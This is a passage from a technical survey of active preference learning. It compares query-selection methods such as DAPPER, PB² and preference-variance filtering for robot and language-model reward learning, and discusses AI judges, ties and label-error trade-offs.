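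PB², a method by Driss and colleagues, trains three policies side by side. One, the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. The other two earn a bonus for visiting states from which a classifier can tell which policy is acting. As a safeguard, they earn this bonus only while their return is at least 90% of the anchor's, and the method switches it off for a while after each reward model update so that the policies can first adapt to the new reward.

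The next table compares PB² with QPA and with a population of policies trained without a bonus, each with its own reward model from an ensemble. Higher returns are better, which in the navigation task means closer to zero.

| Task and number of queries | PB² | QPA | Population without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 | −211 | −406 | −321 |
| Navigation, 10 | −127 | −112 | −116 |
| Maze, 8 | 19 | 31 | 30 |
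| Maze, 20 | 146 | 111 | 107 |

The differences are uncertain because each figure averages five runs with large variation. PB² is also not always ahead. Its clearest advantage was on a walking task where the teacher answered at random if the returns were within 10% of each other. PB² reached a return of about 750, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. With a teacher that never erred, PB² and QPA performed about equally well on the locomotion tasks. This suggests that PB²'s variety helps on those tasks mainly by avoiding comparisons that are too close to judge, whereas S-EPOA and DAPPER also helped with perfect teachers.

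On the locomotion tasks, the population without a bonus did about as well as QPA, because the reward models in the ensemble had become so similar that the policies trained on them behaved alike. Training several policies is therefore not enough if they all train on nearly the same reward. The classifier also has a weakness: it only has to recognise which policy is acting, so it would reward the contrast between robots at 37 and 53 cm just as the distance variant does.

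### What the extra policies cost

DAPPER reached the Medium threshold in less computing time than the single-policy baseline, even though it trains policies from scratch. Kadokawa and colleagues measured this on one graphics card. A round of DAPPER took 13 to 14 minutes, of which training the policy took 12 to 13 minutes and updating the reward model and D took a few seconds. The baseline could use shorter rounds because it never restarted training.

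| Method | Training iterations per round | Total time relative to DAPPER |
|---|---|---|
| DAPPER | New policy each round | 1 |
| Baseline | 300 | about 5 |
| Baseline | 30 | about 2 |
| Baseline | 10 | longer than with 30 |

With only ten iterations, the baseline needed so many rounds that collecting queries took up most of its time. But DAPPER's saving depends on a simulator that can train a walking robot in minutes. If training a policy took a day, 30 rounds would take a month. The researchers acknowledge that training time becomes critical in more demanding settings, and suggest starting new policies from partly trained ones, as long as these haven't been trained so much that the old bias returns. They also suggest using meta-learning to find starting parameters that adapt quickly to a new reward.

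The judge also has to wait about 12 minutes for the next policy after each batch of ten queries, which takes just over a minute to answer at 7 seconds per query. A run of 300 queries would spread 35 minutes of judging over nearly seven hours. A designer could let the judge leave and come back, or train policies for several people in parallel, but the process would still be less convenient than one would expect from the number of queries.

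DAPPER also requires the relevant features to be chosen in advance. Its reward model takes as input the same hand-chosen features that the simulated judge uses, so it does not have to learn from video or joint angles that body height is important. The paper acknowledges that performance is sensitive to this choice and that noisy, conflicting or irrelevant features can lead to a poor policy. It proposes learning the features automatically in future work.

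Two other tasks had more features for the judge to consider. In one, the judge looked at four features of a trotting gait, namely the duration of a leg's cycle and the timing of the other legs relative to it. The other added body height and tilt, for a total of six. At the Medium threshold, DAPPER converged faster than the single-policy methods on both tasks, but with more features, queries became harder to decide and DAPPER needed more of them. The single-policy methods found very few decidable pairs with six features.

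The square root in the scoring formula keeps the typical gap between two random robots about the same as features are added, so the formula alone doesn't make random pairs harder to decide. If the targets lie mid-range, the judge would decide about 15% of random pairs at the Medium threshold with either two features or six. The difficulty more likely comes from pairs of policies that differ in only one or two features, because each feature counts for less when there are more of them. Gradual updates produce many such pairs. The researchers expect that DAPPER may also reach a limit as the number of features grows, and note that six features still leave out qualities such as smoothness and energy efficiency.

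D's estimates are least reliable at the start, when it has been trained on only a few answers but already determines 60% of the reward. According to the paper, this caused no severe instability, partly because there were few features and partly because D averages its predictions over random dropout. With richer inputs, an early mistake could train several policies towards behaviour that the judge cannot distinguish.

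The query counts for DAPPER come from a simulated judge that never errs above its threshold. Kadokawa and colleagues explain that full comparisons would take people too long. The counts don't show how many queries a person would need to answer to train a robot with DAPPER, because D and the reward model would also learn from that person's mistakes. The main results for S-EPOA and PB² also come from simulated teachers.

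## Selecting comparisons for language models, and using AI judges

A language model can provide more variety by writing another answer, whereas DAPPER has to train another robot policy, which takes about 12 minutes. Five answers to one prompt give the learner ten pairs. Zhao and Jun (2026) note in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that developers can also vary the sampling settings or take the two answers in a pair from different models.

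The learner also chooses which prompts to ask about. Liu and colleagues describe a set-up in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action. Many methods treat prompts as independent, so a learner can ask only about the prompts it learns most from.

The reward model has also learned far more before the first comparison. A robot's reward model usually begins with random parameters. For language models, developers often replace the output layer of a pretrained model with one that turns its internal representation of an answer (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B) into a single score. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma", but the user preferred the other's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. A pretrained model may already represent who held the office and whether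 an answer is cautious. In that case, the comparisons only have to teach it how much accuracy and caution matter.

### Uncertain prompts and clear pairs

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether selection helps in online DPO. In this form of DPO, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and the DPO loss updates the policy before the next round. The team compared random pairs with a two-step rule that they call active preference learning:

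1. Rank the prompts by entropy, estimated as the average of −log *p* over the sampled answers, where *p* is the probability the policy gives to an answer. Keep the prompts with the highest values.
2. Among the answers to those prompts, choose the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, the multiple of log(*p*/*q*) that DPO uses in place of a return.

The first step selects prompts for which the policy's output is uncertain, which is different from uncertainty about which answer a judge would prefer. The second step selects pairs for which DPO's formula predicts a clear winner, whereas predictive entropy would select the pairs with the smallest differences. If the implicit rewards are roughly right, the two-step rule should therefore select pairs that are easy to judge.

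The team trained three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B, and the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each task. The team fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with online DPO for 625 steps in batches of 64.

All six judges were AI models. Three were reward models: DeBERTa, which the team considered weak; Skywork, which is stronger; and Beaver, which specialises in safety. The other three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had to pick one of the two answers as the winner. The next table shows how often the GPT-5 judges preferred the model's answers after DPO to its answers before, averaged over three runs.

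| Task and judge | Model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

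Random pairs did better in all six cases. In two of them, active selection left the model slightly less preferred than it had been before DPO. Results with the reward models were more mixed. Across all 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random pairs had the higher win rate in 17, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

Active selection also took 181 seconds for each round of querying and updating, about 20 times as long as random selection. Its one apparent advantage was stability. The team measured each model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after DPO. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with DeBERTa as the judge, its accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs but only 0.4 with active selection. The runs with random pairs varied widely, and some collapsed.

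Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in such fragile settings, but it didn't do so reliably. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on general instructions with the same judge, accuracy fell by 9.4 points with active selection and rose by 1.1 points with random pairs.

### Why random pairs do well

Oh and colleagues attribute this partly to the current policy writing the answers. Every random pair therefore shows the judge something the model actually does, and the answers usually differ. A robot's stored behaviour, by contrast, may include thousands of clips of the same flailing. Oh and colleagues also argue that pretraining leaves little to learn. If training mostly adjusts the style of answers the model can already write, the model can learn the adjustment from almost any varied set of comparisons.

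The number of comparisons probably matters too. A random sample of thousands covers most of what a careful selection would. CLARIFY's lead in the robot experiments was already shrinking beyond 500 queries.

The selection rule may also have been poor. At the start of DPO, the policy is usually identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the second step has nothing to rank. Later, large differences in implicit reward appear where the policy has already moved away from the reference. A judge who confirms such a difference barely changes the policy, because the learner could have predicted the answer.

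The first step has a different problem. As printed, its entropy estimate sums −log *p* over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer, so it favours prompts that draw long answers. For example, a 300-token answer with an average −log *p* of 0.5 per token scores 150, while a 100-token answer with an average of 1.0 scores only 100, even though the policy gave the short answer's tokens lower probabilities on average.

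The experiment is good evidence against using this rule with cheap AI judges, but it doesn't rule out other ways of selecting pairs. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. They leave open whether selecting pairs for diversity would do better.

The extra computing time would matter less with a slow judge. Active selection added 172 seconds to each round, which is less than 3 seconds per label if a round labels 64 pairs. That is far less time than a doctor needs to read two medical answers. But the designer would still need a selection rule that produces more useful labels than random choice does.

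### Spending queries on close pairs

Zhao and Jun propose such a rule for a fixed collection of prompts, each with two answers. The reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a pretrained model. The goal is to predict the preferred answer in every pair, which requires only the sign of the difference in reward between the two answers.

Standard designs ask about pairs whose reward difference the learner has estimated least precisely. Zhao and Jun object that an imprecise estimate may already be good enough. If the learner estimates a difference of 2.0, give or take 1.5, the first answer is almost certainly better. Asking again would narrow the estimate without changing the prediction. Their simpler algorithm, which they call greedy, scores each pair by

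remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference|

and asks about the pair with the highest score. The score is positive only when the range of plausible differences includes zero.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

A rule based only on precision would select A, and one based only on the smallest estimated difference would select C. The greedy rule selects B.

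Their other algorithm plans a whole allocation of queries. For each pair, it divides the standard error of the estimated difference by the size of the true difference. The best allocation makes the largest of these ratios as small as possible:

minimise, over all ways of dividing up the queries, the maximum over pairs of (standard error / |true difference|)

The classical G-optimal design minimises the largest standard error without dividing it by the true difference. Dividing by that difference shifts queries away from pairs with an obvious winner and towards close ones.

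The learner doesn't know the true differences, so it proceeds in rounds. It first collects a batch of answers with a G-optimal design to get rough estimates. In each later round, it drops every pair whose estimated difference exceeds a cutoff, designs new queries to settle the remaining pairs, and halves the cutoff. When no pairs remain, it asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final reward model only to the new answers. This last step adds many queries, but the proof depends on it because the formula for the margin of error holds only when the queries don't depend on earlier answers.

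Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, this algorithm classifies every pair correctly. The number of labels it needs depends mainly on the square of the minimised ratio above, which they call ρ*. Their bound on this number is lower for easy collections, whereas earlier worst-case bounds were the same for easy and hard ones.

They also prove a lower limit on the number of labels any such method needs. If no true difference exceeds 3, ρ* is at most 2.8 times the quantity that sets this limit. If differences can be as large as 5, the factor rises to about 19. This comparison leaves out logarithmic factors, constants and the labels used in the first batch.

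The number of comparisons a learner can save depends on how unequal the differences are. Zhao and Jun consider *d* pairs where answers about one pair give no information about the others. All but one have a difference of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. A G-optimal method keeps asking about all the pairs until it has decided the last one, so the number of comparisons it needs grows like *d*/ε². The greedy rule stops asking about the easy pairs early, so its number grows like *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions give 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. If all 100 differences were equal, the learner could not save any comparisons.

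In this example, about half of the greedy rule's effort goes to a single near-tie. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better answer in that pair only 52.5% of the time, so identifying it by majority vote with 95% reliability would take about 1,100 independent answers. Asking the same judge repeatedly would not provide them, because a person would remember the question and an AI judge that always gives the same output for the same input would repeat its answer. A judge that declares a tie whenever the difference is below a threshold would never pick a winner here if that threshold were above 0.1. The theory excludes exact ties, and the number of labels it requires grows without limit as the smallest difference approaches zero.

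In real data, however, pairs share features, so the learner can often work out which option is preferred in a close pair by asking about other pairs. Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used a fixed Gemma 2 model to turn the text into features and trained only the final layer of weights, with 50 labels per batch and 50 runs. Training on the pairs chosen by the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than training on pairs chosen at random or by four other methods. A D-optimal design did well early but improved little later. Asking about the pairs with the smallest estimated differences started slowly and eventually almost caught up.

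The team had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used the trained reward models to pick the best answer to each. Two larger reward models both scored the greedy rule's choices above those of all five alternatives at three budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero.

Selection beat random choice here, but not in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. The greedy rule had a fixed set of features and a proper estimate of its uncertainty, which are both harder to get when a whole language model is changing. The task was also to predict preferences, not to train a policy. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained on it.

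### Prompts with clearly better and worse answers

A model answers a prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" in nearly the same way every time, so comparing two of its answers teaches it little. Its answers to "How to hack a computer?" may range from instructions to a refusal. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to choose prompts for DPO.

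They sample five answers to a prompt, score them with an existing reward model, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the winner of each pair. Preference variance is the variance of these predictions. Every pair counts once in each order, so the average prediction is exactly 0.5, and the formula becomes

preference variance = average of (P(A over B) − 0.5)²

It is zero if all the answers have the same reward, and it cannot exceed 0.25.

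| Rewards of the five answers | Largest gap | Preference variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.003 |
| 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.082 |
| 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.123 |

This measure compares one reward model's predictions for several pairs, whereas ensemble disagreement compares several models' predictions for one pair. It is high when the model assigns a high probability to one answer in many of the pairs. A filter based on it therefore selects prompts whose answers a judge should be able to tell apart.

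Guo and colleagues give a theoretical reason for preferring such prompts. They show that the size of the DPO update for a prompt has an upper limit proportional to the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. Reducing the variance from 0.125 to 0.001 lowers the limit by a factor of five. Because this is only an upper limit, a prompt with high variance may still produce a small update.

However, the printed theorem calculates preference variance from DPO's implicit rewards, which are all zero when the policy equals the reference model. The variance is then zero for every prompt, so the theorem implies that training can't begin. In practice it does, because an outside judge's labels push the policy in a consistent direction. A second theorem uses the external reward model instead, but adds an error term that is large at the start of training. The experiments are therefore better evidence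 than the theory.

The team divided two sets of prompts by preference variance and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on half the prompts at a time. The table gives win rates, in percent and adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
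| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

Training on the prompts with high variance gave the best results in every row, beating a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. This selection reduced training time but not the number of labels needed, because the reward model had already scored all the answers. For each prompt, the team trained on the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest.

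Another experiment used UltraFeedback's original labels, which Guo and colleagues describe as human annotations. Training on the tenth of the prompts with the highest preference variance gave a length-adjusted win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset and 24.8% before DPO. The experiment didn't include a random tenth, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from preference variance. That comparison would be important because random pairs did so well in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

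The method also needs a reward model before it can choose prompts, though a small one may be enough. With reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, choosing by preference variance beat choosing by the largest reward gap on two datasets, by 1 to 2 points in unadjusted win rate. One likely reason is that a single badly scored answer can create a large gap but affects only four of the ten pairs, as in the second and third rows of the earlier example.

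Guo and colleagues discard the prompts that produce mostly near-ties, whereas Zhao and Jun use extra queries on close pairs, because the two approaches have different goals. A learner that must rank every pair correctly can't ignore the close ones. But if a policy only has to write good answers, choosing the worse of two almost equally good answers does little harm.

### Ties and graded labels

Draws are common in chatbot arenas, but ordinary DPO has no way to use them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* replaces the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with one of the two tie models, which gives a variant called DPO-RK, after Rao and Kupper, and another called DPO-D, after Davidson. Both use DPO's implicit rewards to calculate the difference between the answers:

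d = c · ( log(p_A / q_A) − log(p_B / q_B) )

Here *p* and *q* are an answer's probabilities under the current policy and the reference model, and *c* is DPO's constant multiplier. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the judge's verdict, which may now be a tie.

A tie is most probable when d = 0, which happens when p_A / p_B equals q_A / q_B. Training on a tie therefore encourages the policy to keep the same ratio between the two answers as the reference model. If the reference model is three times as likely to write A as B, the policy should be too, even though the judge considers them equally good. At the start of training, d is zero for every pair and a tie has no effect. Later, it counteracts changes to the ratio that other comparisons would cause. If the judge had to pick a winner by flipping a coin instead, training on that choice would push the two answers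 apart from the first step.

Treating a pair as a tie works less well when both answers are equally bad. If both give instructions for hacking a computer, a tie keeps their relative likelihood the same but doesn't make either less likely, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two. To teach the model to refuse, the learner has to compare one of them with a refusal.

Some interfaces let judges say that an answer is "slightly better" or "much better". The threshold model can handle these graded labels with a second threshold. Suppose the judge calls a tie when the perceived difference is below 1, says "slightly better" when it is between 1 and 3, and says "much better" when it is above 3. With the same logistic noise as before, the chances are as follows.

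| True difference in A's favour | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 22% | 46% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 12% | 38% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | under 1% |

Graded labels help the learner estimate how large a difference is. "Much better" is 4.2 times as likely when the true difference is 3 as when it is 1. For an ungraded "A is better" from the same judge, the ratio is only 1.8. "Slightly better" is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't help distinguish them, but it is evidence against a tie.

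A simpler method is to turn each grade into a soft label, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest at a difference of 1.1. The designer has to choose these numbers. One judge's "slightly better" may also be another's "much better", so a learner that pools their answers would ideally fit separate thresholds for each judge.

### GPT-5 as a judge of robot videos

AI judges can answer thousands of queries without tiring, but they may not indicate when they can't decide. Kadokawa and colleagues encountered this problem when they replaced the human judge in DAPPER's posture task with GPT-5. Models like GPT-5 that take both images and text tend to be overconfident and rarely choose "Can't decide".

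For each query, GPT-5 saw three frames from a reference video and three from each of the two candidates, taken at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. The prompt told it to estimate the robot's body height and tilt in every frame, relative to the reference. It then had to compare the two candidates on each feature with Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain:

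t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates for one video and n is the number of frames. If neither height nor tilt differed significantly (p < 0.1), GPT-5 had to answer "Can't decide". Otherwise it had to choose the video closer to the reference, although it could still decline if the evidence seemed weak.

The test gives GPT-5 a threshold that depends on how consistent its own estimates are. With three frames per video and the same spread in both videos, the averages must differ by about 1.7 standard deviations before GPT-5 should name a winner. If its height estimates have a standard deviation of 3 cm across frames, it should name a winner on height only when the averages are more than about 5 cm apart.

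This works only if the errors in different frames are independent, as Kadokawa and colleagues assumed. If GPT-5 misjudges the height by the same amount in all three frames, the estimates look consistent and the test can be significant when there is no real difference. Running two tests also makes a false alarm more likely. Even with independent errors, at least one test would be significant 19% of the time for two robots with the same height and tilt. The result also depends on whether GPT-5 did the arithmetic correctly, because it had to carry out the tests itself.

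The team ran DAPPER and the single-policy baseline five times each, with up to 1,000 queries per run. The table shows averages and standard deviations.

| | DAPPER | Single-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided answers | 23.6% ± 15.7 | 46.9% ± 16.0 |
| Label accuracy | 84.7% ± 12.8 | 61.9% ± 15.2 |
| Smallest posture error | 0.005 ± 0.002 | 0.318 ± 0.061 |

At these averages, 1,000 queries would give about 650 correct and 120 wrong answers for DAPPER, and 330 correct and 200 wrong for the baseline. The undecided rates and accuracies varied widely between runs, but the final postures clearly differed. For a level robot, the errors are equivalent to being 0.3 cm from the ideal height with DAPPER and 18 cm with the baseline.

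The experiment shows that DAPPER can learn from an imperfect AI judge, and that its varied policies make the judge's task easier. It doesn't show how much the t-test helped, because GPT-5 had the same instructions with both methods. GPT-5 declined almost half of the baseline's queries, yet its answers to the rest were only moderately better than guesses, which suggests that the test was a weak filter.

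Kadokawa and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and mention weak spatial understanding as a further limitation. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so the error rates may be out of date.

### Asking the same question in both orders

A designer can also look for undecided pairs without relying on the judge to report them. The learner asks an AI judge to compare two answers, then swaps their order and asks again. It records a winner if the judge picks the same answer both times, and a tie if the verdict changes.

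Suppose first that the judge always gives the same output for the same input but favours whichever answer comes first, as if that answer were worth *b* more. It will choose the better answer in both orders only if the true difference is greater than *b*. If the difference is smaller, it will choose the first answer each time, so swapping the order will reverse the verdict. The bias therefore acts as a sharp tie threshold, and swapping the order identifies exactly the pairs below it. But a consistent judge with no such bias will never reverse its verdict, however close the answers are.

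Now suppose the judge's verdicts are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, with *b* added to the reward of the first answer. If the two verdicts are independent, the probabilities are as follows.

| True difference | Same winner twice, no lean | Same winner twice, lean of 1 | Label accuracy when the verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 39% | – |
| 1 | 61% | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 91% | 87% | over 99% |

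At a difference of 1, a single verdict from a judge with no lean toward either position is right 73% of the time. Asking in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that agree raises this to 88%, but it takes twice as many calls and leaves many pairs undecided. A lean makes reversals more common but doesn't affect the accuracy of the remaining verdicts, because each answer benefits from it once.

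Multiplying the probabilities of the two verdicts gives

P(A wins twice) = exp(d) / (exp(d) + exp(−d) + exp(b) + exp(−b))

This is Davidson's tie model with the reward difference doubled and ν = exp(b) + exp(−b). A learner can therefore treat reversals as ties in DPO-D without a new formula. It could also use them to train the models that DAPPER and CLARIFY use to predict undecided answers.

A single reversal is still weak evidence. If the judge has no lean, its verdict reverses for 50% of exactly equal pairs, but also for 9% of pairs with a difference of 3. Agreement can also mislead because both verdicts may share the same mistake, as when a judge wrongly prefers long answers and chooses the longer one in either order.

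The method also fails completely for reward models that score each answer separately, since the order of the answers can't affect their scores. Such models can be badly wrong. In one run, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on preferences from Beaver, one such model. Gemma-2B's answers got shorter and shorter, until all 16 that the team sampled after step 500 were empty. Beaver preferred the trained model to the original more than 70% of the time.

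## Query efficiency against label quality

The argument for easy questions is that an undecided answer uses up a query and teaches the learner little, and that judges make more mistakes on close pairs than on clear ones, and these mistakes damage the reward model. A learner with a fixed query budget should therefore accept pairs it is less uncertain about if the judge can answer them more reliably.

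This doesn't mean asking the easiest questions available, because a question is also easy when everyone, including the learner, already knows the answer.

### What 1,000 queries can teach

A rough calculation shows how the balance works. A learner has 1,000 queries and discards undecided answers. Before each query, it expects one option to be better and is right with probability a. The judge's decided answers are wrong with probability e. The judge then names the expected option with probability

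q = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

and each decided answer yields H(q) − H(e) bits about which option is better. This is the information gain formula with the judge's uncertainty fixed at the error rate. The rates in the table are invented.

| Pairs | Undecided | Wrong, if decided | Winner predictable | Bits per decided answer | Bits from 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 20% | 50% | 0.28 | 139 |
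| Middling | 15% | 5% | 50% | 0.71 | 607 |
| Easy | 5% | 2% | 90% | 0.38 | 357 |

Hard pairs yield the least information, because half the queries get no answer and the answers to the rest are unreliable. Easy pairs get 950 answers, almost all correct, but the learner could have predicted most of them. Pairs of medium difficulty yield more information than the other two kinds combined.

Other assumptions change the order.

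| Assumption changed | Hard | Middling | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 139 | 607 | 357 |
| Judge never errs | 500 | 850 | 446 |
| Judge never errs and always decides | 1,000 | 1,000 | 469 |
| Judge errs on 35% of hard pairs | 33 | 607 | 357 |
| Winner of easy pairs 70% predictable | 139 | 607 | 712 |
| Winner of easy pairs 99% predictable | 139 | 607 | 48 |

Hard pairs become more useful than easy ones when the judge never errs. If the judge also decides every query, difficulty has no downside, and the learner only has to avoid queries whose answers it can predict. Easy pairs are more useful than middling ones if the learner can predict fewer than 78% of the winners, but less useful than even hard ones if it can predict more than about 97%. An easy pair can therefore be worth asking about early in training but not later.

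The most valuable pairs are easy for the judge to decide but hard for the learner to predict, like the choice between 2 and 8 m/s for the household robot. If the judge left 5% of such pairs undecided and erred on 2% of the rest, and the learner considered both answers equally likely, 1,000 pairs would yield 816 bits. A learner that can find or create such pairs hardly has to trade query efficiency against label quality.

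The calculation treats each pair independently. In practice, pairs share features, so the answer for one can help predict the answers for others. The calculation also gives a bit of information the same value whether the two segments are nearly equal or very different, although misranking two very different segments would do more harm.

Harder questions probably also take longer to answer. Bıyık and colleagues describe answering time as a burden but didn't measure it. If a hard pair took 10 seconds, a middling one 6 and an easy one 4, the judge would provide about 50, 360 and 320 bits per hour respectively. Easy pairs would provide the most if they took less than 3.5 seconds. But the judge has to watch both clips even when the question is easy, which limits the time saved.

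### More ties, better agents

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against simply avoiding undecided answers. They trained PEBBLE agents on Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, and compared uniform sampling, ensemble disagreement, predictive entropy, coverage-based sampling and hybrids of these, with ten runs for each rule. With 2,000 queries to the Equal teacher, disagreement and entropy drew more "equal" answers than the other rules but still produced agents with higher returns. Coverage-based sampling did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

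The rules that collected the most decided answers therefore did not produce the best agents. Lee and colleagues think this is because the reward model learns a lot from highly uncertain pairs, which more than makes up for the extra ties.

This result may not hold for human judges, because the teacher was simulated. The Equal teacher never makes a mistake outside its tie threshold, so hard questions led to more ties but no wrong answers. In the calculation above, hard pairs also beat easy ones when the judge never errs. The learner also kept the ties and labeled them 0.5, which was nearly accurate every time but might be less accurate with a person.

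The threshold was narrow, at a tenth of an average segment's return, and the comparison covers only one task. The comparison shows that a high share of ties isn't a reason to reject a selection rule, but it doesn't test a judge who guesses.

### How often people err on close pairs

People make more mistakes when two options are close, and CLARIFY's trial with human judges provides rates that can replace the invented ones. Pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement had a discrimination rate of 53% and a label accuracy of 67%, compared with 63% and 87% for pairs chosen by CLARIFY.

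If the learner could predict the winners of these pairs no better than chance, 1,000 queries at those rates would yield about 45 bits with disagreement and 279 with CLARIFY. CLARIFY's pairs were probably more predictable, which would reduce its figure. But even if the learner could only guess at the disagreement pairs, it would have to predict about 96% of the winners in CLARIFY's pairs to eliminate CLARIFY's advantage.

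The trial was small and its rates are rough, but the gap is wide enough that moderately different rates would not change the order. So for human judges, the number of errors seems to matter more than the number of ties.

### Why a wrong answer costs more than a tie

In Lee and colleagues' tests, agents performed better with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which make errors. The Mistake teacher flips 10% of its answers, and the Stoc teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model.

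The information formula suggests why. A judge who calls a tie on 10% of 1,000 evenly balanced queries and answers the rest correctly gives the learner 900 bits, while a judge who answers every query but gets 10% wrong gives only 531. A tie loses the information from one query, but a mistake also makes the correct answers less trustworthy, because the learner can't tell which answers are wrong.

Even 531 bits is optimistic, since it assumes that the learner uses the correct error rate. Suppose 20% of the answers to hard pairs are wrong, but the learner is set to assume 2%. A correct answer raises the probability it gives the better option from 0.5 to 0.98, a gain of 0.97 bits. A wrong answer lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.02, a loss of 4.64 bits. The learner therefore loses an average of 0.15 bits per answer, which is worse than not asking.

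An obvious remedy for labeling errors is to treat the labels as less certain during training. Lee and colleagues tried this with label smoothing, which replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. It made little difference on a walking task with 500 queries to the Mistake teacher, which gives the wrong label 10% of the time. The smoothed labels correspond to an error rate of only 5%, so a stronger correction might have helped more.

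Results with the Mistake teacher are weak evidence for asking easy questions, because it flips answers to clear pairs as often as answers to close ones, so easier questions don't reduce its errors. The Stoc teacher is more relevant because it errs mostly on close pairs.

Such errors can do harm early in training, even though an agent loses almost nothing by confusing two segments of nearly equal value and the Bradley–Terry loss allows for mistakes on close pairs. At that stage, the reward model can't yet reliably identify which pairs are close. Fitting a random answer may change how it scores any feature in which the two clips differ, and so distort its predictions for pairs where that feature matters. With only a few hundred queries, later answers may not correct the distortion.

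### Fine differences near the optimum

Asking only clear questions has a drawback that the 1,000-query calculation doesn't account for. An agent trained to maximise the learned reward ends up choosing among behaviours that all look good and differ only slightly. If the judge only compared good behaviour with bad, none of the answers directly tested the reward model on those small differences.

Suppose the robot should carry its body at 45 cm, and every query pairs a robot between 40 and 50 cm with one below 30 or above 60 cm. A reward model that peaks at 41 cm can fit every answer, and so can one that peaks at 49 cm. The agent would then settle at 41 or 49 cm, and the data would not reveal the error, because both models would also score perfectly on new queries of the same kind.

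Such mistakes are less likely when the reward is simple. DAPPER came close to the ideal height even at the widest threshold, where its simulated judge could never compare two good robots, but its reward model received body height and tilt directly as inputs. A large neural network that must learn from joint angles or video has many more ways to fit the same clear answers.

Zhou and Biyik trained only on clear pairs for three tasks with real robot arms. They paired a successful attempt with a failed one and labelled the success as better, which required no judge. Such labels take little effort to produce and are seldom ambiguous, but they do not indicate which of two successes is better.

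Their work also shows that a reward model that predicts comparisons better does not always train a better agent. In their main experiments, the methods differed markedly in how well their reward models predicted 3,000 randomly drawn comparisons, but policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly. One of several possible explanations is that the policies learned from fixed datasets. Zhou and Biyik point out that when such a dataset contains only expert behaviour, the training algorithm largely ignores the reward and imitates the data.

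Fine differences don't always matter, because a user who is also the judge and can't see a difference after looking carefully may not care about it. A missed difference matters more when the judge sees less than the user will eventually experience, for example if a short clip doesn't show that one gait wears out the motors.

### Questions about what the agent does now

A selection rule can also waste accurate answers by asking about behaviour the agent has since abandoned. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why elaborate selection rules often barely beat random sampling. Those rules select the queries that most improve the reward model overall, but the chosen segments often don't cover the states the agent currently visits, where it needs accurate rewards.

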